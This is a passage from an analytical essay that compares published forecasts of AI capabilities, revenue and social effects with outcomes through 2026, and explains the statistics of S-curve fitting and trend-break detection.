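In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Participants usually give a median and a range. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range is therefore about 30% narrower than a range representing the whole panel, so someone who consults a single expert will underestimate the uncertainty even if the panel is well calibrated.

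The early results on capabilities repeat the tournament's pattern. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel that August, checked its forecasts against later results. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most people did. (Forecasters had already been caught out by this benchmark once: *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that AI beat one survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early.)

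On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average for every group. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd attributes part of the error to assuming that percentage scores rise in a straight line. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, even though the gain looks negligible, and three more doublings would take it to 32%.

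LEAP has also asked about time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that forecasters expected by the end of the year had appeared in the data within three weeks of the survey opening.

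Todd had forecast six hours and judged in October that the forecast was on track. If his forecast is right, the experts' log error will be about 0.57 over eight months.

The experts' short-term and long-term forecasts also fit together poorly. Their forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert did not expect that until 2030. The gap suggests that experts assumed a marked slowdown after 2026, although medians from separate questions need not match exactly, since different people can be in the middle each time. The superforecasters' median for eight hours, 2028, was more consistent with their own short-term forecast.

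### A percentage that was not a probability

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, but one of LEAP's most quotable early results presented this as the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

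Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it comes, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The average share to expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

while the single most likely share is 20%. The expert could therefore answer 23%, 36% or 20% without any change of belief, depending on how they read the question and how they expect the institute to score it. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it.

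The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the design, saying they can score a question about how panelists vote in 2030 even if people still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. They added that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which seems fair. But the 23% is now nearly useless as a record of what experts believed. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option.

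### Virology

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on whether AI would make it easier to start an epidemic. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

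*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 averaged 43.8%, while expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities with internet access averaged 22.1%. The forecasts were at least five years too late, and AI had already matched the virologists before the forecasting study appeared, so part of the error was probably about what AI could already do. That kind of mistake is much easier to fix than a failure to predict future progress, because someone can run the test. It also affects the study's main result. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, which included matching the virologists.

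### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, producing the longest series of AI forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 round that date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year since the 2016 round.

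The long-range forecast shifted by 13 years in a single year, while forecasts for 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, moved by only one year on average. The 2023 results show that the long-range date was only loosely tied to anything researchers could observe. They now serve as a record of opinion before most of the recent progress.

The form of the question affected forecasts more than the news did. The answers of respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such machines implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*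 that analysts also have to make several judgment calls when they fit a curve to each response and combine the curves.

Researchers have not always underestimated AI progress. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which is certainly true of the past few years. But researchers in later survey rounds gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that had appeared in the 2016 survey, so in their judgment the 2016 forecasts for these tasks had mostly been too optimistic.

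### Mathematics

In September 2026, AI solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. Mathematicians had already solved one of the others. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even the most sceptical academics would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved such a problem. His recollection cannot be scored as a forecast, but there are also plenty of dated forecasts.

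The AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which Todd cites, had over 1,000 respondents, whose median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. On Metaculus, only 17 forecasters predicted when an AI working alone would have a solution published in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024). Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, bet on a simpler question, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* LEAP's panel forecast whether AI would solve a problem or substantially help to solve one. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the panel's answers and those of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland.

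| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
| Manifold traders, 2025 | 31% before 2030 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Median LEAP superforecaster, 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Mayland, 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |

The researchers expected a wait of nearly thirty years, but the actual wait was 21 months. That is a log error of −2.8, much worse than the −1.6 of the programmer who guessed ten years for Go.

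Much of the apparent difference between a median of 2054 and a 20% chance by 2030 comes from how the forecasts are presented. If the chance is the same every year, a median 29 or 30 years away means about 2.3% a year, or 13% by the end of 2030. Someone who believes that could report either the 2054 median or the 13% chance in good faith, but the median would sound far more pessimistic to readers.

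The solution is evidence for Mayland's 40% over the LEAP panel's 20%. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now think Mayland's is twice as likely to have been the better informed. The solution alone does not make 20% a bad forecast, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

The panel's forecast looks worse when we consider timing. If its members spread their 20% evenly over the months up to the end of 2030, they gave a solution by September 2026 only a 4% or 5% chance. They probably expected the monthly chance to rise as AI improved, in which case they gave it even less.

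The resolution rules may partly excuse the panel's forecast. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution therefore has to be published by the end of 2028 to count by 2030. For the one earlier solution, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2% almost entirely because of this rule, and suspected that it had also lowered other people's forecasts for 2030. If the panel spread its 20% over the period to the end of 2028, the chance for September 2026 comes to about 7%.

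LEAP's question is still open, and under this rule the experts' score depends on how quickly the Clay institute acts, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. If the institute takes as long as it did last time, the answer for 2030 will be "no", and the experts' 20.4% forecast will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.04. If the institute is quicker, they will score 0.63.

More solutions followed. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists a second version of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, among those resolved with substantial help from AI by late November. The two Millennium solutions were not independent, because an AI good enough to solve one such problem is much more likely to solve another. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of both was therefore higher than the one in 400 that independence would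 imply, and the second solution mostly confirms that the first was not a fluke.

Some people predicted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. That was close to the right date, although OpenAI solved one first. Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else, and was surprised that the rest of the panel seemed not to. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted that AI would soon solve one, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about benchmarks, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

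As with DNA sequencing, the best warning came from people who knew what laboratories were working on, not from the published trend. But outsiders have to decide which insiders to believe, and the cultured meat companies' forecasts were unreliable despite similar inside knowledge.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

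The clearest overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to another survey expected 88% by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. METR time horizons grew about as fast as the scenario's forecasting model implied, but at only two-thirds of the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

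The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging so that a topic with many predictions would not dominate. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised the original 65% to 75%, and using the median prediction would have raised it to 84%. Grouping is the better choice because related predictions, like the tournament's benchmarks, are not independent.

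At 75% of the predicted pace, something the scenario placed a year away takes 16 months, a log error of 0.29. That is about a tenth the size of the researchers' −2.8 for mathematics. However, the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median, and its boldest claims are about 2027 and remain untested.

Todd ranks forecasters in much the same way, finding that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, experts did better, and leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. This ranking usefully describes the past 18 months but is a risky guide to whom to trust next. When nearly every outcome is high, people who usually forecast high will look skilful, as the simulated "extremist" did when Lerch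 and colleagues scored only the highest outcomes. In forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture, however, the more optimistic group did worse.

A fairer test would include things that AI has not done. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, provides a small test of this kind. In January 2026 it gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of completing each of five harder ones. If these forecasts were well calibrated, AI would complete about four tasks in the first group and one in the second. By mid-August AI had completed, or probably completed, three of the first five: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. A fourth, making a coherent four-minute video, looked likely by December. It was unclear whether AI could do the fifth, organising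 a child's birthday party.

The author counted one of the five harder milestones as achieved in spirit because AI had produced original mathematics good enough for a top journal, though it might not have been able to write the paper well. AI was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding for a hundred guests. The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and organising events roughly on schedule. Even so, the tally in August was close to what the original probabilities implied for the whole year, so forecasts can underestimate the average pace of progress and still give a reasonable idea of which tasks AI will manage first.

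## Are the effects of AI harder to forecast than its capabilities?

Benchmark scores matter mainly for their possible effects, such as profits, lost jobs and new laws. The best direct comparison between forecasts of capabilities and forecasts of effects comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, in which the same 421 people made both. Between late November 2024 and 20 January 2025, they forecast five benchmark scores, the revenue of three AI companies and the level of public concern about technology, all for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results.

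### The AI Digest survey

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Log error | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 87% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.08 | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.19 | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 0.28 | 70% |
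| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.64 | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | −1.16 | 73% |

Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. The last column covers the respondents who gave a usable range, about a third of them. Its OSWorld figure may predate a correction that raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

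The average size of the log error was 0.12 on the benchmarks and 0.90 on the other two questions. On average, 81% of the ranges contained the benchmark result, almost exactly the share that should have. Only 58% contained the revenue figure, though that was only one surprise.

Part of the contrast comes from the scale. A score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 62% on Cybench could be too low by a factor of at most 1.6, while revenue has no ceiling. Respondents expected AI to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks and it failed 18%, so their forecast of failures was off by a factor of 2.1, slightly worse than the 1.9 on revenue. Revenue also changed more during the year. Respondents' skill was about the same on revenue (66%) as on Cybench (67%) when measured against a forecast of no change from the figures they saw.

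The forecast for public concern was a clearer failure. Respondents expected concern to more than quadruple, from under 0.5% to 2%, but it reached only 0.625%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. However, in a poll of 1,000 people, the difference between 2% and 0.625% is only about 14 people, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number as their forecast.

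The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was much too low before the announcement and somewhat too high after it, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

The respondents were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Such expectations help in a year of rapid progress, and LEAP's broader panel did much worse on benchmarks for 2026. Within the survey, however, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate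 on benchmarks than the rest. The survey still probably overstates how well most people forecast capabilities. The revenue miss is more striking because this group should have been among the least likely to underestimate AI companies. Respondents who worry about AI may also have been too quick to expect the public to share their concern.

### Revenue

Outdated data explains about half of the revenue error. The survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the listed figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and a log error of 0.33. Cybench had a similar problem, because the survey listed the record as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

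The remaining error came from expecting growth to be slower than it was. The survey contained enough information for a better forecast. It listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $100 million in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Extending both growth rates to December 2025 gives a total of about $25 billion and a log error of 0.2. But the result depends on the dates chosen. OpenAI's revenue grew only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extending that pace would have given a total of about $12 billion.

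Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, although Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it overestimated the pace of capability progress. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may have been too high.

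Even the companies' own projections were sometimes too low. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $4 billion partway through a year for which its "base case" projection was $2 billion.

Trend rules have done better than most of these judgments. Epoch AI found that simple exponential curves fit both companies' past revenue closely. People still hesitate to extend them. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reply noted that straight lines on a graph implied $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026, but that it was hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. It had done so by August, when reports put the two at about $65 billion and over $40 billion, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*.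 (The figures are not fully comparable. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share.)

### Jobs

Forecasts about jobs often start from claims about capabilities. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. "High risk" meant a probability above 70% that automation would be possible, perhaps within a decade or two. With machine learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to extend those judgments to 702. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

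Many people nevertheless read the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and losses on that scale have not happened. US payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025, and Todd saw no large effect of AI on employment by October 2026. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of computerization and accountants 94%. The number of American telemarketers has since fallen by more than half, but the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to 1.6 million in 2024.

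Some of Frey and Osborne's judgments about capabilities look worse than that. They gave software developers and writers about a 4% chance of being automated, which put them among the safest occupations, but writing code and text later became two of the things AI does best.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

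Hinton's prediction about image analysis is hard to grade, because programs matched radiologists on some narrow tasks and did worse on others. But his advice would have been bad even if the prediction had been right. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

Less dramatic forecasts have been more accurate. Most forecasters Todd reviewed expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, a log error of 0.35. Most also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by 2026, though a forecast of no change would have been equally accurate.

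Even when the data are good, it can be hard to tell how much of a change is due to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only 7% by late 2025. The median expert expects little change by 2040. Some panelists blamed AI for the low rate and others blamed the wider economy, and the hiring figures alone aren't enough to tell who is right.

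### Politics and culture

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters earned their reputations when the main question was how capable AI would become. ("Alpha" is investors' term for an edge over the market.) Politics, economics and culture will increasingly shape what happens, and Nardo thinks forecasters are much worse at predicting these than AI's capabilities.

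The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead writer of *AI 2027*. He foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for rival ideological groups. The split did not happen, and the propaganda fell well short of what he had feared.

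An independent grading partly supports Nardo. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were right, 9 were partly right and 7 were wrong. The grader had the impression that technical predictions did better than those about society, but did not count them separately. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The propaganda story covers 2024 to 2026, so its longer horizon may explain some of the difference between subjects.

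The grading was also rough, taking about an hour and relying mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The grader counted this among the most impressive predictions, but Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), treated it as a miss.

Nardo's division between technical successes and political failures is too simple. The list of mostly technical successes includes an economic effect, AI revenue high enough to pay for expensive training runs. Kokotajlo also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. One of his technical errors was expecting AI agents to emerge from training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*. Developers mostly used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

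Kokotajlo's cultural predictions still missed, and his explanation is useful. In 2021, he thought many technology companies leaned left and moderated online discussion accordingly. He expected them to do more of this with AI, and conservatives to build their own systems in response. Instead, companies became less willing to intervene, and some switched sides. He had a trend to extend, but it depended on decisions that a few executives could reverse.

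*AI 2027* also predicted that the Chinese government would have centralised the country's AI laboratories by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

Nardo also finds *AI 2027* less precise than the 2021 story, despite its shorter horizon and larger team, and attributes this to the growing importance of politics. Kokotajlo told Collier he expected the newer scenario to be harder to get right because it also covers more technological change. Even without political complications, two years with several technical revolutions may be harder to forecast than five years with fewer.

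### Why effects can be harder

An effect of AI usually depends on its capability and on other factors, such as how many people adopt it, how much they use it and what they pay. When these factors multiply, their log errors add. Suppose forecasts of capability, adoption, use and price each have a typical log error of 0.3. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error for total spending is √4 × 0.3, or 0.6. If the errors all go in the same direction, because better AI also attracts more customers who use it more, the total error could reach 1.2.

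A capability can have little effect if using it takes too much money or effort. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) suggests that AI agents might already be able to organise a child's birthday party, but only with more setup and expense than anyone would want. Kokotajlo wrongly expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He had not considered that processing the images would be expensive and bring in little extra revenue.

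Effects also tend to have shorter and less reliable records. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers in four areas by the end of 2025. OpenAI changed its rating system in April and dropped one of the areas, persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues then said they could not resolve the question about chemical, biological and nuclear risks either, but Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". The median respondent had given that outcome a 30% chance, so the forecast has either a poor Brier score of 0.49 or no score.

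Political effects can be even harder to isolate. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, had predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections. Critics of data centres won primaries, but the report gave the prediction only partial credit because the effect on the November results was still unresolved.

But economy-wide measures such as growth can be easier to forecast than AI capabilities, because AI is only a small part of what determines them. Suppose an economy would grow by 1.8% without AI, and a forecaster expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points. If AI adds twice as much, growth is 2.2% instead of 2.0%. The forecaster is wrong about AI's contribution by a factor of two, but the log error on growth is only about 0.1. This will stop being true if AI comes to account for much of the economy.

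### How much do organisations slow things down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them wrote earlier for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar argument. One of its examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

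If organisations always changed slowly, AI's effects would be easier to forecast, because "no change" would usually be nearly right. But Kapoor and colleagues think people can remove these obstacles, for instance by reforming how regulators test drugs. Governments did something like this for COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived earlier than forecasters who relied on the usual timelines expected. An effect could therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly after a decision that nobody could have predicted from capability trends.

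Revenue growth is evidence against a simple version of the argument, that customers adopt AI slowly however good it gets. You and Bye report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. They suggest the latest acceleration may have come from coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. Programmers can often start using these tools without waiting for their employer to reorganise, and can test the results by running the code. AI use could therefore grow quickly in programming while hospitals or courts change slowly.

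Spending on AI is also different from benefiting from it. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Organisations may have bought the tools but not yet changed how they work, or the tools may be less useful than their buyers hoped. A correlation across companies can't distinguish between these explanations.

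Forecasters are gradually raising their estimates of AI's importance. LEAP asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to place AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

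Their economic forecasts remain modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that the median respondent in every group surveyed expected US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-term forecasts. Even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only around 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the decline to AI.

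These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the revenue trend continuing for long. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they do not consider this a reasonable forecast. If the economic forecasts are even roughly right, revenue growth has to slow sharply well before then, but forecasters have repeatedly expected it to slow too soon.

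## Can a turning point be recognised before or while it happens?

The growth of AI revenue and solar power must eventually slow, but it is hard to predict when. If growth follows a smooth S-curve, forecasters can rarely estimate the date of the bend from existing data until the bend is close. A sudden change of trend may give no sign in the earlier data, so the best they can hope for is to notice it soon after it starts.

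### Before: fitting an S-curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the equation is almost the same as

y(t) = K × e^(−r × t₀) × e^(r × t)

which is ordinary exponential growth. Early data therefore reveal r and the product K × e^(−r × t₀), but not K and t₀ separately. A forecaster can double the ceiling, move the inflection point later by one doubling time, and get almost the same early curve.

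The curves in this table all start at 1 and at first double about every two years.

| Ceiling | Year 6 | Year 12 | Year 20 | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 39 | 91 | Year 13 |
| 200 | 7.7 | 49 | 167 | Year 15 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 60 | 506 | Year 20 |
| None | 8.0 | 64 | 1,024 | Never |

After six years, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are 6% apart. If the measurements are off by 10%, nobody can tell which curve the data follow.

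Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, studied this problem with about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling has a 90% chance of being within 20% of the true one. The inflection point is halfway up the curve, so the rule applies only once growth has reached it. The rule is also optimistic for real technologies, because the simulated data came from a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, which real growth may not follow.

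AI benchmark scores have a known ceiling of 100%, but it can still be hard to tell when they will start to climb. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that scores on each benchmark follow a logistic curve as models become more capable. On the newest benchmarks, most models were still on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks were. Forecasters seeing the same low scores could easily expect progress later than it comes, as many did with FrontierMath.

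### Hubbert's peak

A forecaster can sometimes get the ceiling from a source other than the curve. The geophysicist M. King Hubbert did this for American oil in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). Cumulative oil production roughly follows an S-curve, and its inflection point is the year of peak production. Hubbert took estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce and drew production curves that added up to those totals. Production would peak in about 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, or in about 1970 if it was 200 billion.

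The country had produced a little over 50 billion barrels by then. A logistic curve through that point, with early growth of 6% a year, peaks in 1967 if the eventual total is 150 billion barrels and in 1973 if it is 200 billion, close to Hubbert's dates. A few years later, the US Geological Survey was using a total of 590 billion, which would have put the peak in about 1995. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depended on the accuracy of the estimated total.

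US production did peak in 1970, about 17% above Hubbert's higher curve (a log error of 0.16 after 14 years), and then stayed close to the curve for roughly two decades. This is one of the best forecasts of a turning point on record, although Hubbert gave two dates and only the later one was right. His forecast for the world was much less accurate. He expected production to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but it was about twice that in 2000 and still rising.

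The American forecast eventually failed because the total amount of recoverable oil was not fixed. The methods behind the shale gas boom also made oil recoverable that earlier estimates had left out. A logistic curve with Hubbert's higher total and peak falls to about 1.2 million barrels a day by 2024, but the United States produced about 13 million, a log error of 2.4. Assuming no change from the 7 million of 1956 would have given an error of 0.6. Hubbert correctly predicted when one way of producing oil would peak, but his method could not predict the rise of another.

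### During: how long a break takes to detect

Once a break has begun, the forecaster has to distinguish it from ordinary noise. Forecasters usually divide the apparent change by its typical random error and treat a result of about 2 or more as evidence of a real change. Suppose the growth rate rises by half the size of the yearly noise, which for a technology with 10% noise is an extra five percentage points of growth a year.

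If the noise scatters independently around a known trend line, the gap between the new trend and the old one is n/2 times the noise after n years. The test statistic from the latest data point is therefore

n/2 = 2, so n = 4 years

Using all the points since the break helps slightly, giving 1.9 after three years and 2.7 after four.

If the shocks accumulate instead, as in a random walk, the gap grows just as fast but the noise grows too. After n years the accumulated shocks are typically √n times as large as one year's shock, so the statistic is

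(n/2) / √n = √n/2 = 2, so n = 16 years

By then, a forecast from the old trend is wrong by a factor of about 2.2. The slower figure is more relevant to technology costs, which Farmer and Lafond found to behave more like a random walk.

Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows the old growth rate exactly and knows when the break began. If the old rate is an estimate from m yearly changes, the random-walk statistic becomes

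0.5 / √(1/n + 1/m)

With ten years of earlier data, this never exceeds 1.6, however long the forecaster waits, because ten years is too short to pin down the old trend well enough to be sure that it has changed.

Large breaks are much easier to detect. In the invented example with a break in 2010, growth rises by 0.35 a year and the yearly shocks are about 0.10, so the statistic reaches 3.5 after one year. Moderate changes are harder to detect and can still make a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

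Checking often also produces false alarms. Someone who calculates the statistic every year for ten years has about a 19% chance of getting at least one result above 2 or below −2, even if nothing has changed. In about half of real breaks, random variation will keep the statistic from reaching 2 by the expected date.

### Economists and recessions

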